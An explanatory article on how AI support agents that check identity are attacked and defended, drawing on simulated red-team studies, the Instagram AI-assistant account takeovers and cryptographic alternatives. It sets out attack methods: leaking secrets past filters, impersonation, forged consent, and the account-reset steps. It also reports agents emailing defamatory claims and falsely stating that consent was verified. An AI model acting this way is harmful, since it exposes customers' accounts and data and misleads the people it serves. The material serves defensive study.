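Das, Amini and Wu tested a filter that blocked a reply if it contained the system prompt or shared a long run of words with it. They tried three attacks on five models with three collections of prompts. The filter kept the attacks' success rate below 5% in 40 of the 45 combinations, but the rate was 32% in the worst case. This was an easy test for a filter, because the attacks asked for an exact copy of a long text and counted as successful only if they recovered nearly all of it.

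Dana's secrets are short, and there are many ways to express them. A filter that looks for "14 March 1987" will miss "the fourteenth of the third" and a remark that she turned 30 in the spring of 2017. A filter that looks for "Biscuit" will miss "it starts with B and goes well with tea". It will also block harmless replies, such as a bakery agent's answer to a question about biscuits.

The SaTML teams ran into this problem. Some of their filters caught the secret in capitals, with letters missing, or in common encodings. Attackers then had the model describe the secret one character at a time, so the string the filter was looking for never appeared. A second language model can check the meaning of a reply instead of its exact words, but it can also be misled. One of the winning teams used such a model but, for this reason, chose not to rely on it. Another found that its checking model made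 unwanted changes to harmless replies if its instructions were at all complicated.

A filter can also reveal a secret through what it blocks. Suppose the filter removes any reply that contains Dana's pet's name. A caller can ask the agent to list popular pet names a few at a time and see which reply goes missing. To prevent this, the filter would have to treat all pet names alike before authentication, whether or not they match her record. A rule that blocks every date of birth, account number or street address doesn't reveal which one is hers, and it is also simpler to write.

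All three winning SaTML defences used decoys, false secrets placed in the system prompt next to the real one. An attacker who extracts a decoy may mistake it for the real secret and stop. But the attackers noticed that the same strings kept appearing, worked out that they were fake, and told the model to ignore them. Decoys would probably work better against someone who can't check their guesses, or whose first wrong guess locks the account.

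A decoy can still serve as an alarm. If the bank adds a false pet name to the model's context and a caller later gives that name as the answer, someone has almost certainly extracted it from the agent. By then the caller may have the real name too, unless the bank never let the model read it.

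## What happened when agents that check identity were attacked?

A verifying agent has to judge whether the caller really is Dana Whitlock, as well as keep her secrets. An attacker who can sway that judgement doesn't need to extract her pet's name first. Researchers have attacked agents' judgement in simulations. In spring 2026, criminals used Instagram's AI support assistant to get into as many as 20,225 real accounts.

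### Three simulated help lines

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. Besides their bank agent, they built an IT support agent that asks employees for an email address and a security answer, such as a mother's maiden name, and a freight dispatcher that asks for a phone number and an account number. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, all of which take in speech directly.

GPT-4o played the attacker, with a synthetic voice. It received a goal and one of five personas: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a confused elderly person, or someone who claimed to work for the company. Each conversation could last up to ten remarks by the attacker and ten replies. By the researchers' description, GPT-4o attacked each model 50 times for each goal, ten times with each persona. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and decided which attacks had succeeded.

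The researchers ran the attacks both on agents that could read customers' raw records and on agents that could only query them.

| Model | Identity check bypassed, agent reads records | Private data leaked, agent reads records | Either of these, queries only | Extra privileges gained, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 16.8% | 0% | 4.4% |
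| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | 18.4% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 21.2% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.4% | 20.8% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2 Audio | 18.0% | 27.8% | 0% | 14.8% |

Taking the records away from the model ended both the bypasses and the leaks, for strong and weak models alike. Choosing a better model at most halved the rates.

The bank's leaks in the leakage column went to an attacker who had already passed as the customer. The attacker had no valid login when it was trying to bypass the identity check, but for every other goal it started with one and used it. These leaks still matter because an impostor can use the details elsewhere.

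The last column covers privilege escalation, where a caller persuades the agent to do something the customer isn't allowed to do, such as raising a credit limit past the bank's rules. Query-only access lowered these rates for all seven models but didn't eliminate them, because the attacker wanted an action rather than information. The simulated software may explain some of the failures. The bank's credit-limit tool could approve requests automatically during attack tests, so a model that only passed on a request might have counted as a failure.

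Query-only access also did little to stop *data poisoning*, in which a caller plants false information that the agent stores and later acts on. These attacks succeeded in 7.2% to 15.2% of attempts. If a caller can plant a note that Dana has already proved her identity, the agent may not ask the next caller who claims to be Dana for proof.

### How much does a zero prove?

An attack that fails 50 times in a row may still work sometimes. If each independent attempt had a 5.8% chance of success, 50 straight failures would still happen 5% of the time. With a 5% chance of success, they would happen about one time in 13, and a bank using that agent would let in about 50 impostors for every 1,000 calls from impostors.

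There may have been 250 attempts rather than 50. GPT-4o's bypass rate of 10.4% would mean 5.2 successes out of 50, but it is exactly 26 out of 250, and all seven bypass rates fit 250 attempts. With 250 attempts, the same calculation would put the highest plausible rate at about 1.2% instead of 5.8%. The text of *Aegis* also gives 20.8% as the top bypass rate for agents that could read records, while the main results give 18.0%. For authentication, the higher figure appears only in a separate run, in which Grok 4.1 played the attacker.

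The main finding holds despite these slips. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, let the impostor through 9.2% of the time when the model could read records. With queries, it stopped all 50 attempts, which would have had less than a 1% chance of happening if queries had made no difference. The six other models also stopped every attempt.

A bigger gap is that the researchers didn't test an impostor who already knew the customer's answers. Their attacker had to bluff or guess its way past the bank's check. A criminal with a stolen file would give Dana's phone number and say "Biscuit", and the software would return a match. Query-only access doesn't prevent this. The judge might not have counted it as a bypass either, since its instructions defined a bypass as disclosing or doing something protected *without* valid authentication. The zeros therefore show that the model stopped letting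 attackers bypass the check, but not that the check could tell Dana from somebody who knows her answers.

People were better than GPT-4o at getting past the identity check. Li and colleagues had three people attack the agents that could read records, with the same limit of ten turns. These people got past the check 13.6% to 22.0% of the time, depending on the model, and beat GPT-4o by three to five percentage points on every model. On the other goals, they did better than GPT-4o against some models and worse against others. Three people is a small sample, and they never attacked the query-only design, so nobody knows whether a practised fraudster would have found a way through that GPT-4o missed.

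The attacker's choice of persona barely mattered. Letting the attacker switch personas during a call also made little difference, with bypass rates of 8.4% to 19.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that their strict written policies left the agents little room to respond to appeals for sympathy. They also saw a hint of bias between male and female attacking voices, but the bypass rates differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

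### The same impostor in a new channel

An agent that spots an impostor may not recognise that person in the next conversation. Shapira and colleagues saw this with Ash, the personal agent that rejected a researcher posing as its owner in one channel but obeyed the same researcher in another. In the first channel, the researcher had repeatedly asked for other people's data before posing as the owner. Ash had become suspicious, stopped cooperating and told the researcher to go through its owner.

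Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026, and its judgement in the first channel was sound. But its suspicion was recorded only in that channel's history. A bank's agent has the same weakness if it starts each call with no record of earlier ones. An impostor it catches can call back five minutes later and reach an agent that knows nothing about the first attempt. Counting failed answers against the account solves part of this, but the agent also needs to record its other grounds for suspicion, such as a caller's odd questions about how the check works.

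Impersonating the owner can also hurt people who have no account with the agent. In another of these tests, a researcher posed as the owner, made up an emergency that included defamatory claims about someone, and asked the agent to spread the story. The agent emailed it to its full mailing list.

### Faking the account holder's consent

An attacker can claim that Dana has agreed, instead of posing as Dana. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, studied this with three AI agents. The first shares sensitive information with the second, and the third then tries to get the second to reveal it through simulated email and messaging apps. All three ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

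Zhang and Yang had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the transcripts and rewrite the attacker's instructions until the attacks worked. It then rewrote the defender's instructions until they stopped working, and the cycle began again. The researchers scored each leaked item by how soon it leaked:

leak velocity = 1 − log(l) ÷ log(l + 1)

Here *l* is 1 if the item leaks in the defender's first action, 2 if it leaks in the second, and so on. A leak in the first action scores 100%, one in the second 37% and one in the tenth 4%. An item that never leaks scores zero. The figures below are averages of these scores, so they aren't the share of conversations that leaked.

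| Stage | What the attacker or defender did | Average leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Attacker asked directly | 3.4% |
| First new attack | Claimed to have the person's consent and said it was urgent | 76.0% |
| First new defence | Required explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Second new attack | Posed as that person and sent the confirmation | 42.2% |
| Second new defence | Checked the sender at every step and contacted the person if necessary | 7.1% |

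In the second attack, a confirmation supposedly from the person concerned came from the attacker's own email account. It satisfied the defender's rule that it must receive a confirmation, and nobody had told the defender to check who sent it. Zhang and Yang believe this would never work on a human.

The final defence takes the agent through fixed stages, which it must complete before sharing anything. But the stages are only instructions in a prompt, so the model has to be good enough to follow them. With GPT-4.1 as the defender, nothing leaked. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, did slightly worse with the final defence (11.6%) than with the one before it (9.4%).

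The search used only five scenarios, chosen because direct requests rarely worked in them. In 100 other scenarios, the final defence kept leak velocity to 4.9% against the stronger of two adapted versions of the second attack, compared with 32.4% for the earlier defence. Zhang and Yang then had trouble finding a third attack that did more damage, though a determined criminal might find one.

The impersonation attack also worked outside the simulation. GPT-5.1, working through OpenAI's Atlas browser with a live Outlook account, disclosed a person's mental health diagnosis in three of five trials, and wrote that it had verified the consent. In the other two, it flagged the message as suspicious. Five trials are too few to estimate a useful success rate, but they show that the problem isn't confined to a simulated inbox or a small model.

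### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, announced that its AI support assistant could reset passwords and do other work on people's accounts. By the end of that month, a Telegram channel was describing how to abuse it, according to Koebler (2026), in *Hackers Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to Instagram Accounts*, which the news site 404 Media published. The takeovers went roughly like this:

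1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account holder, and started a password reset.
2. The attacker asked the AI assistant to link a new email address to the account.
3. The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the attacker entered it.
4. The attacker chose a new password.

The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* adds that TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in one of the hackers' videos had received a code. Meta repeated the IRS's mistake by sending the code to an address the attacker had just supplied.

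Attackers could also get around location checks. When Meta announced the assistant, it promoted AI's ability to notice when a login from an unusual place is followed by a password change. But an attacker who knows the account holder's city can connect through a nearby server, and lists of desirable usernames and their holders' cities were circulating on Telegram.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. That is about 450 accounts a day on average, though the pace seems to have picked up sharply in the last few days, when instructions spread widely. The victims included the dormant Obama White House account, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which they could resell.

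Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count for that state an upper bound. Meta counted people without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of these people may have been getting back into their own accounts. The newsletter *this week in security* reported the national total as "at least 20,225", which presents an upper bound as a minimum. Meta's count could still be too low. If attackers were already using the method in March, as the Telegram channel claimed, the count starts too late to include their first victims.

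Two-factor authentication, where a login needs a second proof such as a code from a phone, seems to have protected people. Meta told the attorney general that an attacker with a new password could log in only where the owner hadn't switched it on. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the group behind one of the videos also said the method failed on accounts with such protection. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) suggests that some attacks got around it, but the hackers' account is stronger evidence because they have little reason to understate what their exploit could do.

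### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check?

Most news coverage said hackers had tricked a chatbot. The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a blog post that other outlets relied on heavily, called the attack prompt injection. Meta, however, told regulators that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug "in a separate code path" was at fault. That code should have compared the address the caller supplied with the one on the account and rejected a mismatch, but it sent the reset link anyway.

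Each explanation implies a different repair. If attackers persuaded the model, the model had the power to decide who got an account, and Meta could train or instruct it to be more suspicious. That would help some of the time, until an attacker found a more convincing story. If the code lacked the comparison, a more suspicious model would have been a poor substitute for it. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have given away the same accounts, and one correct comparison would stop the attack however the caller worded the request.

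The material the hackers published fits Meta's explanation at least as well as the other explanation, that the agent was persuaded. In the videos, the hackers named the account, gave a new address and said thank you, without disguised instructions or an elaborate story. The agent did what it was asked, so "persuaded" is a strong word. Meta's planned repair, an address check in the recovery software before any reset begins, also fits its explanation.

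Still, Meta was explaining its own failure to officials who might punish it, and "functioned as intended" omits that the intended design let a stranger request a reset link at any address, with only one comparison to prevent a theft. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* points to the obvious second safeguard, a confirmation sent to the old address or to a device the owner had already used. With that safeguard, the bug would have confused some account holders but led to few thefts.

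Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, some users still reported losing accounts two days later, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Some of those users may have lost their accounts the previous weekend and only noticed later.

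The system that let strangers into accounts also locked out some of the real owners, and Koebler reports that victims could find no way to reach a human. By the end of the year, recovering hacked accounts had become a wider problem for Meta. On 3 December 2026, Meta made commitments in its *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026) about how it handles such recoveries, and the commissioner put an investigation on hold in return.

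### Did attackers fake their victims' faces?

Several outlets also reported that Instagram sometimes asked for a video selfie, and that attackers passed this check by feeding the victim's public photos into an AI video generator. If true, this matters because many companies see face checks as the solution to weak security questions.

The claim that the hackers used AI video generators has no solid source. The Decoder attributes it to The CyberSec Guru, whose author is anonymous, and MacRumors repeats it without giving a source. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* makes the claim in its headline but doesn't mention video generators in the text. It also contradicts the headline by saying that accounts with two-factor authentication were safe. Koebler and Krebs on Security examined the hackers' own material, and neither describes fake faces.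 Meta's letter doesn't either.

Attackers could well have used a generated video of a face, because video generators can make a short clip from photos. But nobody has published such a clip, a test or a named witness's account from this case, and the attack shown in the videos didn't need a fake clip. The Instagram case therefore doesn't show how well face checks resist attack.

### Weaknesses around the model

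Other services besides Instagram had similar holes. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests that De Ceukelaire ran on real companies' agents. He co-founded Intigriti, which connects companies with hackers who report flaws for a reward, and his findings earned more than $50,000 over a few weekends. Three kinds of weakness concern identity.

Some agents took the address shown on an email as proof that the account holder had written it, and then acted on that person's account. Zhang and Yang's simulated agents made the same mistake with forged consent, but here the accounts were with real services.

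Other agents limited failed attempts, but an attacker could reset the count. One emailed a one-time code to the account holder and stopped accepting guesses after a few wrong ones. However, its count depended on information the caller supplied, so a caller who changed that information got more guesses at the same code.

The checks also differed between chat and phone. An attacker who faced a careful chat agent could instead call the same company's automated phone line, which might accept caller ID as proof of identity or ask for only a few digits. In one case, the tester took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number, so the phone line can't have been counting failed guesses properly.

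Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how many agents De Ceukelaire attacked without success, so their findings can't show how common these flaws are. They also make a living from finding flaws, but companies paid for the reports, so the problems were real. The second and third kinds have little to do with the model's gullibility. The agent may have worked correctly while the software alongside it failed to count how many times someone had guessed.

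### People at the help desk

Human staff also fail to check identity, and their failures have been more expensive. In July 2025 the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, over a 2023 cyberattack. According to Clorox's complaint, a hacker phoned the desk, claimed to be an employee who couldn't log in, and got a new password and a reset of the employee's multi-factor authentication. Clorox alleges that the staff didn't ask for proof of identity, although Clorox had given Cognizant a procedure for checking it. The company estimates the damage at about $380 million.

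Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, not to manage its security, and blamed Clorox's own defences. So far this account of events comes from a lawsuit, and the other side disputes it. The dispute resembles the argument over Instagram, because the party that talked to the attacker says another part of the system was responsible for stopping the attack.

A few months before the lawsuit, criminals attacked several British retailers. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company expected to lose about £300 million in profit from the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords.

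Criminals bribed overseas support workers at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customer records. Coinbase disclosed the theft in May 2025 and told Maine's attorney general that it affected 69,461 people. The records included names, addresses, the last four digits of social security numbers and images of identity documents. The thieves wanted to call the customers and pose as Coinbase, and these details would make the calls more convincing.

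### Are AI agents immune to social engineering?

Companies that sell AI agents can use cases like these to attract customers, and at least one has stated that AI agents are not susceptible to social engineering, the practice of manipulating someone into breaking a rule or giving away information.

An AI agent can't be bribed with cash and has no reason to copy customer records for its own profit. It also doesn't get bored on its fiftieth call of the day and skip the identity check to save time. A bank that replaced bribable workers with agents would remove one source of theft, but the engineers and contractors who can read the agents' logs could still be bribed.

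In tests by Li and colleagues, callers used ordinary conversation to get past the identity check on every model that could read records, and human callers were better at it than software. Zhang and Yang's agents fell for claims of consent and urgency. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied gave in to guilt after it published a researcher's name without permission and the researcher rejected each apology as inadequate. The agent deleted names from its memory and promised to leave the server before its owner stepped in. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as vulnerable to trickery.

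The narrower claim that a caller can't persuade a database would be true. The software that produced the zeros in Li and colleagues' results would protect a human clerk's customers equally well if the clerk couldn't override it. A vendor whose agent is safe because of such software should get credit for the software, and a buyer should ask what the agent can do without it.

We don't yet know whether AI agents are easier to fool than people. Human staff in the Belgian study of privacy requests let impostors through more often than any of the simulated agents did. But those impostors could forge documents and had weeks to work, while GPT-4o had ten turns on the phone. A fair comparison would send the same impostors to human and AI agents with the same rules and tools.

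A mistake by an AI agent can spread further than one by a human clerk. A fraudster who has fooled one clerk must start again with the next, who may be more careful. Every copy of an AI agent runs on the same model and code, so a method that works once will probably work for anyone who hears about it, at any hour, until the company notices. Instagram's attackers had at least six weeks. But a company can fix or switch off every copy at once, whereas Clorox could hardly have retrained a contractor's whole help desk that quickly.

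## Can the agent check identity without seeing the secret?

When Li and colleagues let their agents query customer records but not read them, no impostor talked an agent past the identity check. An agent that doesn't have Dana Whitlock's answer can't reveal it, and only the bank's software can decide whether the caller's answer is right. A bank can build this separation around any model:

1. The caller gives a phone number and an answer, and the model sends both to the verification software in a tool call.
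2. The software finds the account and checks that it has attempts left. It compares the two answers, counts any failure against the account, and returns only "pass" or "fail".
3. After a pass, the software creates a session token. This is a long random string, and the bank's server records which account it belongs to.
4. Each time the model asks for a balance or a transfer, the server looks up the token and refuses any request about another account.
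5. When the call ends, the server cancels the token.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. In the simulated bank that Li and colleagues built, the model supplies both the token and the account number for a transfer. If the server checked only that the token was valid, Dana could authenticate honestly and then move money out of a stranger's account. The bank can also prevent the model from leaking the token by keeping it out of the model's context and having the bank's own code attach it to each request.

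If only the verification software can create a token, it doesn't matter much if the model wrongly concludes that it knows who is calling, because writing "I have verified you" doesn't create one. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, a 2026 study of self-issued authentication, describes a model that accepted a user's claim to be its developer and then claimed to see hidden details of its own configuration. The study didn't show that the user gained any real access, but it warns that an application must never treat such a judgement as a login.

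This table follows an impostor who knows Dana's phone number but not her pet's name.

| What the caller does | If the model reads the record | If separate software checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives Dana's number | Her record, including "Biscuit", enters the context | Only the number enters the context |
| Guesses "Buddy" | The model compares the names and should refuse | The software compares them, counts a failure and returns "fail" |
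| Asks for a hint | The model may give one | The model has no answer to hint at |
| Says the bank has waived the check | The model may agree and read out the balance | The model may agree, but the server refuses to send the balance without a token |
| Learns the name elsewhere, calls back and says "Biscuit" | Pass | Pass |

### What still leaks

When Dana says "Biscuit", the name still enters the model's context, and probably a recording and a transcript as well. For a PIN, the bank can avoid this by having her use the phone's keypad and sending the digits straight to the verification software. A chat agent can open a separate form. A pet's name spoken aloud is harder to divert because some system has to turn the sound into text, so the bank would need to remove the name from the logs afterwards.

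An attacker can also use the pass or fail result to test guesses. NIST allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row with one method on one account, and lets agencies set a lower limit. A hundred guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a six-digit code. NIST also advises services to disregard earlier failures once the customer gets in, so an attacker gets a new set of guesses after each of Dana's successful calls. Over several months, those guesses could reveal a fixed answer such as a pet's name, though they help little against a code that changes every time.

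After Dana passes the check, her data enters the context and the model can send it to the wrong place. It might email her statement to a mistyped address, or follow an instruction an attacker hid in a payment description. The token doesn't prevent this, because Dana has authenticated.

### Why hashing protects short answers poorly

The verification software has to store something to compare answers with, and a thief may steal its database. Salted hashing protects long passwords well but does little for short answers.

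Suppose the bank stores a salted hash of Dana's four-digit PIN. A thief who has the hash and the salt can hash every PIN from 0000 to 9999 with that salt until one matches. Even if the bank uses a deliberately slow hash function that takes a tenth of a second per guess, trying all 10,000 PINs would take less than 17 minutes. The bank's limit on failed attempts doesn't help, because the thief is guessing on their own computer.

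The salt does slow down a thief who wants everyone's PIN. Without it, one list of 10,000 hashes would work for the whole bank. With a different salt for each customer, the thief has to compute a new list for each one. For a million customers, that would take one processor almost 32 years, but a thousand processors would need only 12 days. A thief can guess pet names the same way, starting with common ones such as Lucky and Buddy. By contrast, a random password of 15 characters, the minimum length NIST allows for a password used on its own, has about 4 × 10²⁹ possible values.

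NIST recommends adding a step that uses a secret key, which the service stores apart from the hashes and preferably in protected hardware. Then a thief who has only the database can't test guesses. For a four-digit PIN, this key provides nearly all the protection.

Hashing also requires an exact match. A model could put the caller's words into a standard form, such as a school's full name, before the software hashes them, and it wouldn't need to see the stored answer. The bank would have to do the same when Dana first registers her answer, and the model would have to give the same answer the same form each time.

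### Testing a secret without sending it

Even with hashing, the bank's software receives Dana's answer whenever she gives it. *Password-authenticated key exchange* avoids this by letting two parties test a shared secret without sending it. Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The OPAQUE Augmented Password-Authenticated Key Exchange (aPAKE) Protocol*, specify a version in which the bank never learns the password, even at registration. In outline, a login works like this:

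1. Dana's device converts her password into a mathematical value *h*. It picks a random number *r* and sends the bank hʳ. Because *r* is random, this reveals nothing about *h*.
2. The bank has a secret number *k* for her account. It raises what it received to the power *k* and sends back hʳᵏ, along with some data saved at registration.
3. The device removes *r*, which leaves hᵏ. Dana's device couldn't have calculated this without the bank, and the bank never sees it. The device uses it to rebuild a private key.
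4. The device proves to the bank that it has the right key. A wrong password would have produced a different key, and the proof would fail.

The bank's reply lets Dana's device check whether the password was right before the bank can. An attacker could therefore test a guess and disconnect. Bourdrez and colleagues advise the bank to count every login as a failure unless a valid final message arrives. They also advise sending a realistic fake reply when no such customer exists, so that an attacker can't find out who banks there.

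Nobody can do this arithmetic aloud on the phone. If the bank's agent did it for Dana, she would have to tell the agent her password, which OPAQUE is meant to avoid. OPAQUE therefore needs software on her side, such as an app or a web page. But a customer who has a banking app can usually prove who she is without remembering anything, so OPAQUE is more useful to a website that wants to keep using passwords than to an agent answering the phone.

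OPAQUE also has some of the weaknesses of hashing. The password must match exactly, and a thief who steals the bank's records and secret keys can still guess short passwords offline. *Hybrid PQ-PAKE* (2026), a draft of a possible successor, says that an attacker could record OPAQUE sessions today and decrypt them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

### What could replace the questions?

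The alternatives to security questions check whether the caller controls something that belongs to Dana. NIST calls a method phishing-resistant if it keeps her from giving an impostor anything usable, even if the impostor has fooled her.

| Method | What the agent sees | How an attacker could get round it | Phishing-resistant, according to NIST? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | The code, if the caller reads it out | Trick Dana into passing it on, or take over her phone number | No |
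| Approval in an app | Pass or fail | Trick or pester Dana into approving | No |
| Call-back to a known number | Whether someone answers | Take over the number or forward its calls | No |
| Passkey | Pass or fail | Persuade Dana to sign in on the real site to approve the attacker's call | Yes |
| Digital identity credential | Pass or fail, and any details she shares | Persuade Dana to present it to the real bank to approve the attacker's call | Yes, if signed for one named recipient |

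**One-time codes** are fairly harmless in an agent's context because they can't be reused. But an attacker can call the bank pretending to be Dana while calling Dana pretending to be the bank. The bank texts her a code, and she reads it to the attacker, who reads it to the bank's agent. NIST accepts codes sent over the phone network only if the service offers an alternative, warns customers of the risk, and plans for when NIST stops accepting them. The service should also check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code. NIST doesn't accept codes sent by email for ordinary logins.

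**App approvals** used to ask only for a tap on "Yes". NIST no longer accepts this, because attackers sent request after request until some people approved one to make the requests stop. The customer now has to copy a code between the login and the app. On a call, the agent could read out a number for Dana to type into her banking app. This stops a careless tap, but an attacker who is also on the phone to Dana can repeat the number to her.

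Unlike a code, **a call-back** removes an impostor from the conversation unless they control the number on file, because the bank hangs up and calls that number. But somebody else in Dana's house may answer. Under NIST's rules, answering isn't enough, because a check over a second channel must also use a short-lived secret.

**A passkey** is a cryptographic key kept on a person's device. The bank sends a random challenge, the device signs it once Dana has unlocked the key, and the bank checks the signature against a public key. The public key isn't secret, so a thief who steals the bank's copy can't use it to log in. The device also ties each passkey to one web address, so the key works only for that website, as NIST explains in its plain-language guide. If Dana visits a perfect copy of the bank's site at another address, her device won't use the bank's key.

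**A digital identity credential** is a signed statement about a person, such as a digital driving licence, that they keep in a wallet app on their phone. NIST counts it as phishing-resistant only if the wallet signs each presentation for one named recipient. This prevents a fake shop from collecting Dana's credential and presenting it to her bank.

Passkeys and wallet credentials give the agent nothing worth extracting, but they protect a connection to a website or an app, not a phone call. Suppose an impostor calls Dana, posing as her bank's fraud department, then calls the bank on another line, claiming to be Dana. The bank's agent sends a sign-in link to Dana's phone, and the impostor tells her to follow it. She signs in on the genuine site with her genuine passkey, and the bank wrongly concludes that the impostor is Dana.

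The bank can close this gap by having customers start the call inside the app after they have signed in, which makes the call part of the same session. If that isn't possible, the sign-in page should at least show that Dana is approving a phone call already under way, and show what the caller wants to do.

Banks might also want their voice agents to recognise Dana by her voice, but NIST forbids voice comparison. It allows other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints, only together with a physical device.

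### How login challenges worked at Google

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how well several of these methods stopped real attackers. They examined about 350,000 attempts to break into Google accounts, nearly all from early 2018, in which Google had asked for extra proof of identity. They sorted the attackers into bots, phishers who had tricked people out of their passwords, and attackers who targeted particular people.

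The last column shows how many honest users passed when Google challenged them on a device or network it already knew. A dash means that the researchers had too few cases or that Google didn't use the challenge there.

| Challenge | Bots blocked | Phishers blocked | Targeted attackers blocked | Honest users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Approval on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 35% |
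| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 45% |
| Code to backup email | 100% | 92% | – | 22% |
| Security question | – | 93% | – | 37% |
| Naming the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% | 48% |
| Giving the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | – | 62% |

A security key is a small device that, like a passkey, works only with the right web address. The two targeted attacks on accounts with security keys also failed. All the security-key results come from only a few cases, as do the results of targeted attacks for the email address and phone number.

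Phishers could often give the phone number and the last login location, probably because their fake login pages had collected both. Security questions did much better, at 93%, but Doerfler and colleagues attribute this to victims forgetting the answers and so being unable to give them to the phisher. When phishers did try to answer, they were wrong 78% of the time. Only 22% of honest users trying to recover an account passed, so security questions would be of little use for letting Dana in, even though they keep out attackers.

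Honest users had less trouble than the low pass rates suggest. In the test reported in the last column, people could skip the challenge after five seconds and go straight to their account, and many did. Of those who attempted an answer, 98% entered the texted code correctly and 93% approved the phone prompt. More than 97% of users got into their accounts soon after seeing a challenge. Still, many people evidently didn't have their phone within reach or didn't want to fetch it.

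Phone approvals stopped more phishing and targeted attacks than texted codes did. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that this was because the prompt showed the type and location of the device trying to log in, while a texted code did not. However, NIST has since stopped accepting this kind of approval, in which the user simply taps "Yes". Attackers changed their methods after 2018, so the exact percentages are out of date. The advantage of a key tied to a web address should last longer, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fake site.

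Google also chose the strongest challenge that each account allowed and didn't let someone who failed it switch to a weaker class. A verifying agent needs the same rule in its software. Otherwise an impostor who can't produce Dana's passkey will say that her phone is broken and ask for the security question.

### Blocking data whatever the model writes

*Information-flow control* governs where the model sends Dana's data after she has authenticated, which none of these methods does. It labels each piece of data with a list of who may read it. Software outside the model tracks the labels and checks them before any data leaves. The basic rule, as *Flowsh* (2026) states it, is that data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

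When the model combines data, the result may go only to people who appear on all the labels. *APPA* (2026), which assumes that the model may request any tool call at all, writes this as an intersection:

readers of the combined text = R₁ ∩ R₂

Suppose only Dana may see her savings account, but she and her brother may both see their joint account. If the agent summarizes both accounts in one document, only Dana may receive it. The software will stop the agent from emailing it to her brother, however good the model's reasoning is.

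The software can't detect which facts the model used in a sentence. Once the model has read Dana's savings balance, the software must, to be safe, treat everything the model writes afterwards as if it might contain the balance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, where the labels spread until they cover everything and the agent can no longer send even a harmless message. Practical systems therefore need exceptions, and someone or something has to decide when to make them.

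Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built such a system, called FlowSeal, and tested it against eight attacks. They started from the defence that Zhang and Yang had developed by simulation, which instructs an agent to check the sender at every step and ask the person concerned for consent. They found three ways around this defence, none of which looked like a request for information. One presented the disclosure as a contribution to a shared document. Another asked the agent to tidy a list of true and false statements, which left only the true ones. The third split the request and the disclosure between two channels.

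With FlowSeal, software intercepts every attempt to send or share something. It lets messages through to people the data's owner trusts and blocks those to known bad addresses. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and answers only "safe" or "blocked". The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| Attack | Zhang and Yang's instructions | FlowSeal |
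|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Tidying a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In one passage, Shim and colleagues give 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the two-channel attack, but both are far above 2.2%. When they repeated the shared-document attack with two other models running the agent, it leaked about 60% with the instructions and less than 2% with FlowSeal. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack got 34.7% of the items past another published defence and nothing past FlowSeal.

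Much of this protection depends on the model that compares messages with records. When the researchers replaced its verdict with an automatic "safe", leaks in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With an automatic "blocked", leaks stayed near 1%, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. The strict rule works regardless of what any model writes, but the exceptions that make the agent useful depend on a model's judgement. That model is harder to mislead than the agent because its input never includes the attacker's conversation.

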